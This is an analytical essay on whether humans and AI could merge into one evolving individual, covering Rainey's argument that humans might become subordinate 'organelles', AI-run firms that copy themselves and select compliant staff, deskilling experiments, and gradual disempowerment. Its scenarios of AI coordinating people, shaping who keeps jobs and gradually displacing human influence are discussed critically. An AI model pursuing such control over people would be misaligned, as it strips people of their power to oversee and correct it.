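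One objection is that a law could also make parents hand down hammers, which affect how well people live and have improved in design over many generations. Rainey accepts much of the comparison, but answers that AI learns from people and responds to them immediately, so people and AI could adapt to each other far faster. This is a good reason to expect rapid change, but a weaker reason to regard the AI as part of the child rather than as a valuable possession, because in the thought experiment the law is mainly what keeps the two together.

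Today's AI assistants are also less personal than the devices Rainey imagines. People who use the same chatbot generally share the same weights. Their own part is a much smaller store of settings, notes and past conversations, and the company can replace the model that uses it. A child who inherited that store would get something more like a family diary than a mind its parents had shaped. For humans and AI to count as one individual, the store would also have to affect how many children people had, fairly consistently, over many human generations.

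### New individuals from within a lineage

Because humans made AI, a merger between them would be an autogenic transition, unlike the merger of two separate microbes that produced the complex cell. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* looks for precedents in living things and in human culture.

Living things often produce new components without becoming new individuals. When a cell duplicates a gene, the copy may gain a new function, but it remains part of the same cell. Occasionally, a new component separates from the organism that produced it. One cancer of dogs began in the tissues of a single animal and now spreads from dog to dog, and similar cancers infect Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. The tumour cells vary, multiply and evolve as their own Darwinian population, harming the animals they live in.

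A component that escapes its group can also become part of that group's life cycle. In laboratory experiments, mutant microbes that exploited a simple group sometimes started new groups, much as eggs and sperm start new animals. This is the closest precedent for a union with AI, but the mutants were living cells and close relatives of the rest of the group. Rainey gives no example of a manufactured object that became part of a new individual.

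His claims have become more cautious. In 2023 he called transitions between humans and AI "imminently realizable". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), a summary of the later paper, stresses that it "does not predict that this will happen" and only sets out how biologists could recognise it. The institute announced a workshop on the subject in Plön for November 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

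### Three routes to a composite

Rainey describes three routes by which humans and AI might come to evolve together. They differ mainly in what reproduces.

One route is for AI to last and improve without reproducing. Rainey puts today's large language models on this route. Companies retrain them and keep the improvements, which he compares to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on acquired traits. Such AI could influence which people do well and have children, but the composite would not reproduce, because only its human part would leave offspring. This would be true even in Rainey's borderline case, a society that lets people reproduce only in combination with particular AI systems. A few models also serve enormous numbers of people. If everyone relies on the same model, composites hardly differ in their AI part, so selection has little to act on.

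Rainey argues that language models do not count as reproducing because they do not do so independently. But farmers control the reproduction of wheat, and wheat is still a Darwinian population, so human control alone can't disqualify AI. Even if a model's successors counted as its offspring, the model and its users would not form a composite, because a company releases new models regardless of when the old model's users have children.

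Another route is for AI systems to form lineages that reproduce, vary and evolve, and then to enter partnerships with people. The composite would reproduce if each AI lineage stayed with a human lineage from one generation to the next. Researchers have long studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer, but people don't depend on them. People do rely on today's software agents built on language models, but these don't ordinarily form lineages. If they did, their interests could diverge from those of their human partners. Rainey expects that a stable partnership would then need ways to punish cheating or to choose a better partner, as many partnerships between species do.

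*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans and AI as two populations, where AI activity affects how fast humans reproduce. In the model, AI behaviour generally shifts to whatever grows best under current conditions, though the paper acknowledges that the organisations that develop and deploy AI may do much of the selecting in reality. The two populations influence each other's evolution, but that alone does not make them one individual, since fig trees and their wasps also do this and have not merged.

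Ideas might also be what reproduces. *Cognition spaces* (2026) points out that computers can now copy memes, which are pieces of culture that spread from mind to mind, quickly and with few resources. It suggests that over long periods, pairs of humans and AI could become a new unit of selection. But memes spread between strangers as well as from parent to child. The more freely they spread, the less a new pair will resemble the pair it came from, and the harder it will be for selection to act on pairs.

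The remaining route is AI that children inherit as part of their development, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. It generalizes his thought experiment about inherited devices, and the composite would reproduce as long as the rule of inheritance held. The nearest present-day examples are phones that parents hand down, and apps, subscriptions and settings that they set up again for their children. Rainey calls these cultural transmission and does not claim that they have produced a composite. He also regards a beaver's dam as part of the environment, even though it can outlast the beaver and help its descendants. To form a composite, AI would have to become part of how a child develops, in a form that depended on the parents and that the child later passed on.

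The routes through AI lineages and inherited AI could end in the same place. In one case an independent partner would gradually become tied to human families, and in the other an object that people made would become part of what they inherit. Either way, the result would be families of composites. (Rainey also considers companies that merge with AI and leave descendant companies.)

### Reasons to doubt a human transition

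People have long depended on tools and language without merging with them. Children learn a language from those around them, need it for much of their thinking and later pass it on, which is close to what Rainey requires of inherited AI. Yet he counts language among the inventions that changed human evolution without creating new individuals. One likely reason is that a whole community shares a language, so it does little to distinguish one family's descendants from another's. An AI that everyone used would have the same limitation, however much people needed it.

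According to Rainey, human societies have not become individuals in this sense either. One society may expand and replace another, but societies do not produce offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives. McShea gives four reasons to doubt that human societies have gone through a transition like those in the rest of biology. All four have some relevance to a union between humans and AI, though his paper is not about AI.

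McShea's first reason is that human groups have weak boundaries. He defines an entity as a set of parts that have more to do with one another than with anything outside, and selection can act only on such entities. People may belong to a family, a workplace and a tennis club all at once, which blurs the boundaries between groups. Human-AI pairings overlap even more, since one person may use several assistants while one model serves millions of people. A device that belonged to one person and learned only from them would largely avoid this overlap.

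McShea also argues that societies undergo the wrong kind of selection. Things can succeed by lasting, by growing (as when a single aspen spreads across a hillside) or by reproducing. McShea considers reproduction the only one of the three that builds complex adaptations, because it creates many new variants and tests them at the same time. Societies mostly last or grow. Today's AI models do too, since a company keeps a model going by retraining it, and the model grows by gaining users. People paired with inherited AI would be better placed than societies to evolve complex adaptations, because the pairs would reproduce whenever the people had children.

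His third reason is that people do not specialise permanently. They can change jobs, whereas ants of different castes have different bodies and a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. Human societies also have no separate reproductive caste. Almost any small group of people could found a new society, because it would probably include women who could have children and also do most other work. Humans and AI differ far more than two people do, so a composite would have a built-in division between its parts, although many tasks can move between them.

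Finally, the parts of a new individual usually become simpler. The ancestors of mitochondria lost most of their genes, and the cells of animals and plants have fewer internal structures than single-celled organisms that live alone. McShea finds no comparable loss in humans. Human brains have probably shrunk over the past few thousand years, but he thinks the evidence is inconclusive, and people can still survive alone in the wild, while their cells cannot. If people stopped practising a skill because AI had taken it over, the loss would be milder, since their children could learn it again.

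McShea is more cautious than Carmel and colleagues' summary of his paper suggests. He calls much of his evidence "impressionistic", takes no firm position on whether human societies are individuals and does not consider transitions that are still under way. He also accepts that humans might become part of a larger individual by a new route, in which case his reasons might not apply. A merger with a machine would be a new route. His reasons are therefore more useful as a list of signs to look for than as proof that a merger can't happen.

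*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) makes a firmer case from reproduction alone. The members of a modern society may be unable to live without one another, but that does not mean the society has offspring. Some researchers would relax the definition to include any cohesive group. Nejad Kourki replies that the theory would then lose what makes it useful, which is that it explains a whole's adaptations by selection among wholes that reproduce. The same reply applies to anyone who concludes that humans have merged with AI because they depend on it.

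Nejad Kourki also draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who points out that people learn from many others besides their parents, so a cultural trait often has no clear line of descent. This problem is extreme for AI models, because developers train them on the writing of vast numbers of people. An assistant inherited from one's mother would contain what it had learned from her as well as what it had learned from all those other people.

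Other researchers are more open to a human transition. Yohay Carmel's *Human societal development* (2023) covers the growth of societies over the past 12,000 years. According to Nejad Kourki, Carmel judges societies by their size, how specialised their members are and how far the members can live apart, and finds six steps from forager bands to a single global network. A society can score highly on all three without having offspring, so Carmel and Nejad Kourki's disagreement is partly about what counts as an individual. Timothy Waring, in the abstract of a 2026 talk at the KLI, a research institute near Vienna, blames vague definitions for much of the confusion. He proposes that culture has replaced genes as the main way humans inherit traits. McShea agrees that selection can work through culture as well as genes. If Waring is right, AI could become part of human inheritance without any change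 to human DNA, but the composite would still have to reproduce.

### One evolving unit need not be one mind

People who talk of merging with AI sometimes don't mean an evolutionary merger. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* (2026) reports on a working group that met in September, was partly funded by Google, and plans to publish a position paper. James Evans, one of the organisers, said that comparing humans and AI to merging organisms offers a different way to consider the possibility that AI "in some sense becomes part of us". AI could become part of how people think even if people and AI never reproduced together.

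Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, separates the two ideas. A human-AI composite would be an evolutionary individual if selection acted on it as a unit. To be a cognitive individual, it would have to hold and revise its understanding of events as one system. Shi looks for influence in both directions, for content that lasts beyond a single exchange, for its use in several kinds of thinking and for correction when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose that a person and an AI both keep a record of the same event. Evidence of a shared memory would include the person's recollections changing the AI's record, and the record measurably changing how the person later remembered the event. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration:

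| Level | What distinguishes it | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Use as a tool | Removing the AI leaves the person's usual ways of thinking unchanged | Current tools |
| Cognitive support | AI finds or reorganises information, but the person keeps the goals and the judgement | Common today |
| Repeated coupling | Each partner's next step regularly depends on the other's, in a routine that lasts | Emerging |
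| Partial sharing of information | Joint records and feedback make later behaviour depend on the shared history | Possible in some agents and workflows |
| Full cognitive integration | Human and AI jointly maintain and revise an understanding of events and use it across many tasks | Not established |

Heavy dependence does not guarantee a high level. A driver may be lost without navigation software, but Shi still counts it as an external aid. An evolutionary individual also doesn't need to think as one, or at all. The archaeon and the bacterium became a single cell, though neither had a mind. Under Rainey's imagined law, a person who never used the inherited device could still be half of an evolving pair, provided that the device somehow affected how many children the family had. Someone who consulted AI about every decision would not be part of such a pair if their children started with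 a new AI instead of inheriting the parent's.

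## Why might humans end up as the organelle?

Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI that spreads through society as a single system with no central location, advising people, passing information between them and learning from their responses. It would not need to reproduce, though it would probably change its own code. In time it could become the informational centre of a combined individual and coordinate what people do, remember and decide. Humans would supply reproduction, energy and bodies. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes humans in this scenario as possible "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity".

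Rainey had raised the worry two years earlier, in a 2023 article for *Max Planck Research*. He expected that both partners would lose the ability to reproduce alone and that both would serve the new whole. Who served whom would be "a matter of perspective", he wrote, but he feared that AI would have the upper hand. People living inside such a union might have little awareness that their ancestors had ever been independent.

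Hochberg is calmer about it. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, he points out that the parts also lost their autonomy in many earlier transitions, and that those transitions led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. Both could be right, because an arrangement can be stable as a whole but bad for one of its parts. According to Rainey's article, selection on the whole favours whatever helps the whole, even if it harms the parts.

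### The argument in five premises

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey turns this fear into an argument. It applies only if humans and AI have first become a single evolving individual. Its premises are:

1. In every known transition, the parts lose autonomy to the whole.
2. The partners do not share control of the whole equally.
3. Once selection acts on the whole, it makes no difference which part came first or made the other.
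4. Control goes to the part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information.
5. In a union of humans and AI, that part could be the AI.

If all five hold, humans could end up like mitochondria, necessary to the whole but subordinate within it. Rainey argues only that this is possible, because nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will be in command.

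### Lost autonomy and unequal control

The first premise has good support. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves separately, and most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants after the animal dies. But this is partly true by definition, since a union whose parts could still reproduce independently would not count as a transition. The premise therefore implies that humans in a true composite could not have children outside it, but it implies much less about other kinds of freedom, such as choosing where to live.

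Every part also loses autonomy, including the one in charge. Neither a nucleus nor a mitochondrion can live outside the cell. If humans and AI merged, AI would lose autonomy too, so we can't tell from this premise which of them would be subordinate.

Rainey could reply that a whole also evolves ways to control its parts. His 2023 paper gives the example of cancer, in which a cell stops responding to the body's controls and multiplies for itself. Composites that restrained self-interested people might do better than those that did not. That is plausible, but the same selection pressure would also favour restraints on self-interested AI.

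Rainey uses the complex cell as evidence for unequal control, and control in the cell is indeed unequal. But by his own account, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus and the bacterium became the mitochondrion. The archaeon is also usually thought to have been the host, so the cell is not an example of a host losing control. If humans are the established partner and AI is the newcomer they are taking in, the cell is a better precedent for humans staying in charge than for humans becoming the organelle.

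The best answer to this objection is that the nucleus controls the cell because it holds the genes, regardless of which partner was originally the host. If AI came to hold most of the information that a composite passed on, it would be in the position of the nucleus despite arriving second. If one of the models in which the nucleus descends from a microbe that once lived inside another turned out to be right, it would provide a precedent for the inner partner taking control. For now, the evidence from cells supports the claim that one partner usually ends up with more control, but it doesn't show which partner that would be.

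### Whether a head start would protect humans

Rainey is right that selection doesn't favor a partner for having made the other. It depends only on whether the composite leaves more offspring than its rivals. But origins affect where each partner starts, and humans start with a large advantage because, at first, people could abandon the arrangement and survive, while the AI could not.

This advantage gives humans time to shape the partnership, but it might not last, and it doesn't guarantee that they will always run it. If people became as dependent as Rainey expects, they could no longer threaten to leave. The ancestor of mitochondria could presumably once live alone too, but its descendants still became organelles.

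### Which part is best placed to coordinate

The fourth premise is close to a truism, since it means that the part best placed to take control will take it. To support the argument, it needs a reason why selection would favour control by one part. AI-coordinated composites would have to leave more offspring than human-coordinated ones, and nobody has evidence of this because no such composites exist.

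The three tasks that Rainey lists could also be split between the partners. AI might manage the flow of information while people still decided when to have children and which AI systems to build. Those who share Rainey's view can answer that a partner who controls information can influence everything else. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology says that AI already affects people's choice of romantic partners, their careers and their access to education. These influences on family life are real, but newspapers and matchmakers also influenced it. AI would control these decisions only if people could no longer act against its advice.

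Rainey and Hochberg's own division of functions is a problem for the last premise, because it leaves reproduction to humans. Carrying the pair's reproduction is the best single sign of a host, and humans would also carry it under Rainey's imagined law on inherited devices. Elsewhere in the 2023 paper, he considers people who inherit all their gut microbes from their mothers, and compares them to insects with inherited symbionts. Humans, like the insects, are the hosts in that comparison, and they would also be the hosts of an inherited AI.

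Rainey's best defence is that the partner that carries out reproduction need not control it. A cow carries her own calves, but the farmer decides whether she breeds. The bacterium *Wolbachia* travels in insect eggs and affects which eggs survive. Rainey suggests that future AI devices might determine how information passes between generations, and that powerful AI systems might even impose the rules that bind the partners together. Humans would then carry out the composite's reproduction under AI's direction. This would make humans subordinate, but the argument assumes that AI gains a power over inheritance that people now hold, so it isn't evidence that AI would gain that power.

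Another difficulty is that the AI in the 2025 paper does not reproduce, so humans and AI have not become one individual in the scenario where AI most clearly runs things. People could still come to depend on this AI and take direction from it, but they would be organelles only in a loose sense. Rainey and Hochberg treat such a system as a scaffold that could make a later merger more likely.

### Whether the faster partner would take command

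A model of symbiosis suggests that the partner that changes faster can end up worse off. In a merged human-AI system, that partner would be AI, because developers release new models every few months while a human generation takes decades. AI's speed might therefore make it less likely to take control, even though it seems like an advantage.

*Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) models a host and a symbiont that can each give up something to help the other. The symbiont adapts faster than the host. Suppose that a partner who gives full help loses 1 and the one who receives it gains 4. If both help fully, each has a net gain of 4 − 1 = 3.

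The host can do better by being stingy. It gives nothing to a symbiont that does not help, and slightly more than a quarter of full help to one that helps fully. A helpful symbiont then receives slightly more than 4 × ¼ = 1, which just covers its cost of 1. A symbiont that refuses gets nothing, so it still pays to help. The host, meanwhile, gains almost 4 − ¼ = 3.75. In general, the symbiont does best by helping fully whenever

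H₁ − H₀ > c/b

Here H₁ is the share of full help that the host gives a fully helpful symbiont, and H₀ is the share it gives one that does nothing. The symbiont loses c by helping and gains b from the host's full help. Because symbionts adapt quickly to what their host offers, hosts compete by offering just enough to stay above this threshold.

Frean and Abraham then simulated 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each. After about 20 host generations, the symbionts were gaining, on average, less than a tenth as much as the hosts. If AI adapted quickly to whatever people rewarded, and people changed slowly, this result would favour the humans.

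The model's limits weaken the comparison. It is about which partner benefits, and a partner can benefit without being in control. It also requires the host to reward each symbiont separately. When the simulated hosts responded only to their symbionts' average behaviour, cooperation collapsed on both sides. One person among millions of users has little power to reward or punish a shared AI model. Human habits also change faster than human genes, so people may do most of the adjusting. Speed alone is therefore a poor reason to expect either partner to take control.

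### How a firm could reproduce

Rainey's most concrete suggestion involves businesses. Businesses differ and compete, but like societies they seldom leave offspring. Successful ones mostly grow, and failed ones disappear.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes how AI could change this. A firm's routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions could become part of its AI systems. Someone could copy those systems to a new place, where the systems would recruit new people and produce a firm much like the first. Competition would favour firms that reliably produced successful copies of themselves. Rainey thinks these firms would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines and decisions.

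*A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* (Schönfeldt, 2026), a conference abstract from the University of Vienna, develops the idea further by considering organisations in which people and AI agents work together like colleagues. He argues that firms rarely reproduce at present because training people and transferring a way of working are expensive. AI agents can learn from their human colleagues and then be copied, which removes much of the cost. New staff fill the jobs that still need a person.

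Schönfeldt expects competition between organisations to make people and AI agents more dependent on one another. Once AI agents are good enough, organisations that combine them with people could outperform those staffed only by people. Only organisations that earned enough could found others. A stronger division of labour would help organisations compete, and would also increase their members' dependence on one another. He thinks political and religious organisations might evolve in a similar way.

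Schönfeldt calls his results preliminary. He compared the properties of such organisations with the conditions for past transitions, and has no data or simulation. His proposal does not independently support Rainey's, since Rainey thanks him for ideas about business structures and Schönfeldt draws on Rainey's paper.

### One firm that founds two others

Suppose that a bicycle-repair firm has ten employees and an AI system that sets prices, orders parts, schedules jobs, and hires and trains staff. The firm might reproduce as follows:

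1. The owners copy the AI, with everything it has learned, to two new firms in other towns. Call them North and South. Each has its own money and can fail without bringing down the others.
2. Each copy hires ten local people and trains them as the first firm trained its own staff. None of them has ever worked for the first firm.
3. The AI in North keeps the original hiring rule. In South, it finds that repairs finish sooner when staff follow its schedule exactly, so it starts to hire and keep people who do.
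4. South makes enough money to found two more firms, and copies its new rule to both. The original firm and North found none.

At first no firm has South's rule. Once South adopts it, one firm in three has it, and after South starts its two new firms, three in five do. If those three each start two more and the others again start none, nine of 11 firms have it. Most firms now have compliant staff, though nobody set out to make workers obedient and no worker's character has changed.

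The result depends on my assumption, in the third step, that firms earn more when their staff comply with the AI. Staff who overrule an AI sometimes catch its mistakes. If those mistakes were costly, firms that kept such staff would earn more and start more firms, and the same process would spread independence. Compliance becomes more likely as AI makes fewer errors that people can catch.

Firms might not reproduce either. Owners who can copy their AI may prefer to open branches under one company, which is growth rather than reproduction. Such a company can also update all its AI systems at once, which would erase the differences that selection needs. Franchise chains already copy their methods to new places and hire local staff, but a typical franchise doesn't found chains of its own. For lines of firms to evolve, the offspring would have to stay separate long enough to change, compete and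 reproduce.

### What has happened so far

The closest real case is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. The company behind it, Andon Labs, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Luna also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop did not need.

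*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee dismissed in August had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, but that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. An AI that loses track of its own rules is poorly suited to the role of cell nucleus, though better systems may overcome this weakness.

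Andon Labs also uses AI to run other businesses. Fortune (2026) describes a café where the lead agent screened applications, held telephone interviews and made job offers. In each business, one agent is in charge and others handle tasks such as purchasing. The shop's employees legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. The businesses share a design and an owner, but the reports do not describe any of them founding another.

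| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| AI recruits people and directs their work | Observed on a small scale, with human owners and some human review |
| AI influences who keeps a job | Observed in one dismissal, for lateness, which people approved |
| People copy an AI system to another business | Feasible now, since software is easy to copy; passing on a whole firm's learned way of working is conjecture |
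| The new firm resembles its parent and founds firms of its own | Conjecture |
| Competition favours some lines of firms over others | Conjecture, though competition between single firms is familiar |
| Successful lines keep the people who comply | Conjecture |
| People can no longer live or have children outside such firms | Conjecture, and neither Rainey nor Schönfeldt explains how it would happen |

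### Whether the employees would be organelles

The last step in the table matters most for the comparison with mitochondria. In the bicycle example, the firms reproduce but their employees do not reproduce with them. The staff in South are not descended from the staff of the first firm, and their children may never work for either. The parent firm passes its offspring the AI and its rules for choosing people. The employees are more like the bacteria in *Euplotes*, the single-celled organism that regularly takes in new bacteria and discards the old ones.

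Frean and Abraham's model applies better here than it did to people and their assistants. It assumes that each new host takes in fresh symbionts from outside, as a new firm hires staff, and Frean and Abraham themselves compare hosts to companies and symbionts to employees. If the firm's rules last for many years while workers come and go, the firm is the slow partner and can offer the workers little more than it takes to keep them helpful. Employees are protected mainly by being able to leave. Frean and Abraham point out that this gives hosts a reason to make leaving harder, and suggest that legumes may do so when they wall in the bacteria that supply them with nitrogen.

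Some humans would also control the AI. The owners of the bicycle firm choose its goal, pay for the copies and can switch the AI off, while their employees would take orders from it. Rainey's conclusion about humans in general would follow only if the owners lost control too, perhaps because firms that left more decisions to AI drove the others out of business. Until then, the mechanism could make many workers subordinate to AI without making humanity an organelle. Those workers could even be less secure than mitochondria in one respect, because a cell needs its mitochondria and can't get new ones from outside, while a firm can replace any worker who isn't essential.

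## How far do humans and AI depend on each other now?

Humans could become organelles like mitochondria only if they became unable to live without AI and the combined system still needed them. People already rely on AI in many ways, but they could easily give up much of that reliance.

### From convenience to obligate dependence

The mildest kind of dependence is convenience. Someone who drafts emails with AI works faster, and returns to their old speed without it. Loss of skill is more serious, because the person does worse without AI than they did before they started using it, or worse than similar people who never used it. Researchers can test for this by taking the AI away and making either comparison.

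An institution can come to rely on AI even if its staff lose no skill. Suppose a hospital dismisses half its radiologists because AI reads most of the scans. Those who remain may be as good as ever, but there are too few of them to cope if the AI fails. Outages and bans would provide evidence of this kind of reliance, because they show whether an institution still has the people and procedures to carry on. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a small test. Programming in Italy did not stop, although *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the ban affected experienced and less experienced programmers differently.

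Human dependence on AI would be obligate, like that of mitochondria on their host cells, if people could not survive or have children without AI. Nobody has found that this is so, and humans did both without AI until very recently. But such dependence could arise without any change in human bodies or skills. Farmers could not feed everyone now alive without synthetic fertiliser, so the present population depends on fertiliser even though the species does not. People would depend on AI in the same way if it ran the food supply and nobody could take over in time.

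### What happens when people lose access to AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports the best-known school experiment. Nearly 1,000 high school students practised mathematics, some with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed to protect their learning, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48%, and the protective version raised them by 127%. When the researchers took both away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The protective version largely avoided this harm.

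These students used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice, so they probably learned less from the practice. That matters, but it is different from an expert losing an established skill, because the students had not necessarily lost anything they once knew.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 adults. In each, some participants could ask an assistant based on GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip problems without penalty, so the researchers used skipping to measure how readily people gave up.

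| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (could be chance) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could qualify by copying its answers, so more weak solvers may have stayed in the AI group. The second experiment screened everyone before the AI was available, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

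How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI reported using it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same share as people who had never had AI. Since participants chose how to use it, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A session of 10 to 15 minutes is unlikely to erase arithmetic learned at school. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who don't struggle with a problem never find out what they can do. The participants also had little reason to try, because their pay did not depend on getting the answers right.

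In Cruces and colleagues' experiment, pay did depend on performance, and using AI did not make people do worse once it was taken away. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a problem at an imaginary business and propose a solution in an email to their boss. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant, which greatly improved their work. Everyone then answered questions about the case without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among heavy AI users, those who had also put sustained effort into the task did much better afterwards.

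The follow-up was about the same business problem, so it tested whether people had understood the work they handed in, not whether they could solve a new problem alone. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn from a task while AI helps them, but weaker evidence that their general ability is unharmed.

Other studies fit this mixed picture. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a randomised study of 52 software developers learning a new programming library. Those who had worked with AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the rest. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores with AI overestimated how well they did later. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review, which reports that several studies found no advantage once AI was gone, and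 sometimes worse results. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) distinguishes uses of AI that replace a learner's thinking from uses that support it. That distinction seems the best summary of the experiments so far, and it means that having AI in a classroom or office does not by itself make people dependent.

### Experienced doctors and colonoscopy

Evidence about skills people already have comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a much-discussed study that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published that year in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.

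Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021, then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

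The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the two groups differed. The researchers adjusted for several differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remained. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds the objection, from the published debate, that neither the average number of adenomas found per patient nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. One might expect both to fall if the doctors had lost skill.

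A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
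|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly after AI once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results might differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor used to the software's marks may search less thoroughly on a day without them but later recover the habit. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. But the Norwegian study has its own weaknesses. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies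 in the last phase, and the most experienced had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the medical evidence and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting any loss is. The Norwegian trial, which is not among the review's nine main studies, gives further reason for caution.

### Whether lost skill returns or passes to children

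None of these studies found a loss and then followed the same people while they practised without AI. Liu and colleagues tested people only right after they lost access to the AI. The Norwegian results suggest that any effect on doctors may fade, but they can't show a recovery because the researchers had not detected a loss.

None of this work shows a loss passing from parents to children, who can still learn what their parents have forgotten. But the loss could persist if trainees relied on AI from the start, which medical educators call "never-skilling", and eventually nobody was left to teach the unaided skill.

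The limited evidence about trainees is encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

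Skills may also change rather than disappear. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) point out that writing and calculation aids often led people to reorganise mental work and specialise. They worry more about AI because it can also take over the weighing of evidence, which people must do to judge whether the AI is right. Their paper is an argument and contains no measurements.

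Rainey predicts that selection would deepen dependence through inherited changes over many generations. Experiments that last minutes or months can't test this, but they do show that some people perform worse without AI before any such selection has begun.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Sánchez also describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If results like these held in real clinics, a hospital might have more reason to ask why it should keep doctors involved at all than to worry about them losing their skills.

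Kulveit and colleagues generalised this concern in 2025 under the name gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI system suddenly seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part, and AI could remove that need:

1. In the economy, firms replace workers with AI and then leave more of the management to it. People earn less from work and have less say in what firms do.
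2. In the state, AI takes over the work of officials. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour or taxes on their wages has less reason to listen to them.
3. In culture, AI produces more of what people read, watch and discuss, and so influences what they want.

Each change can speed up the others. For instance, firms that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and a culture that admires AI can make people more willing to hand decisions over to it. The argument is a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone.

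Some critics accept much of the forecast but doubt that it is bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, could make better decisions than selfish and closed-minded humans, so refusing to hand over control might be a serious mistake. It also raises the possibility that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. This is more plausible in the early stages, when people still have jobs, votes and money to use as leverage, than later, when employers may no longer need the workers who would strike.

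Another reply is that people could live on what they own, as many pensioners do, with AI managing their investments. But ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and someone who lives entirely on investments, unlike a worker, has no wage to fall back on if they lose them. People might also keep formal control without much real power. British taxes still go to "His Majesty's" Revenue and Customs, though the king has little say in how the government spends them. But the history of monarchy also supports the critics, because people noticed that kings were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed.

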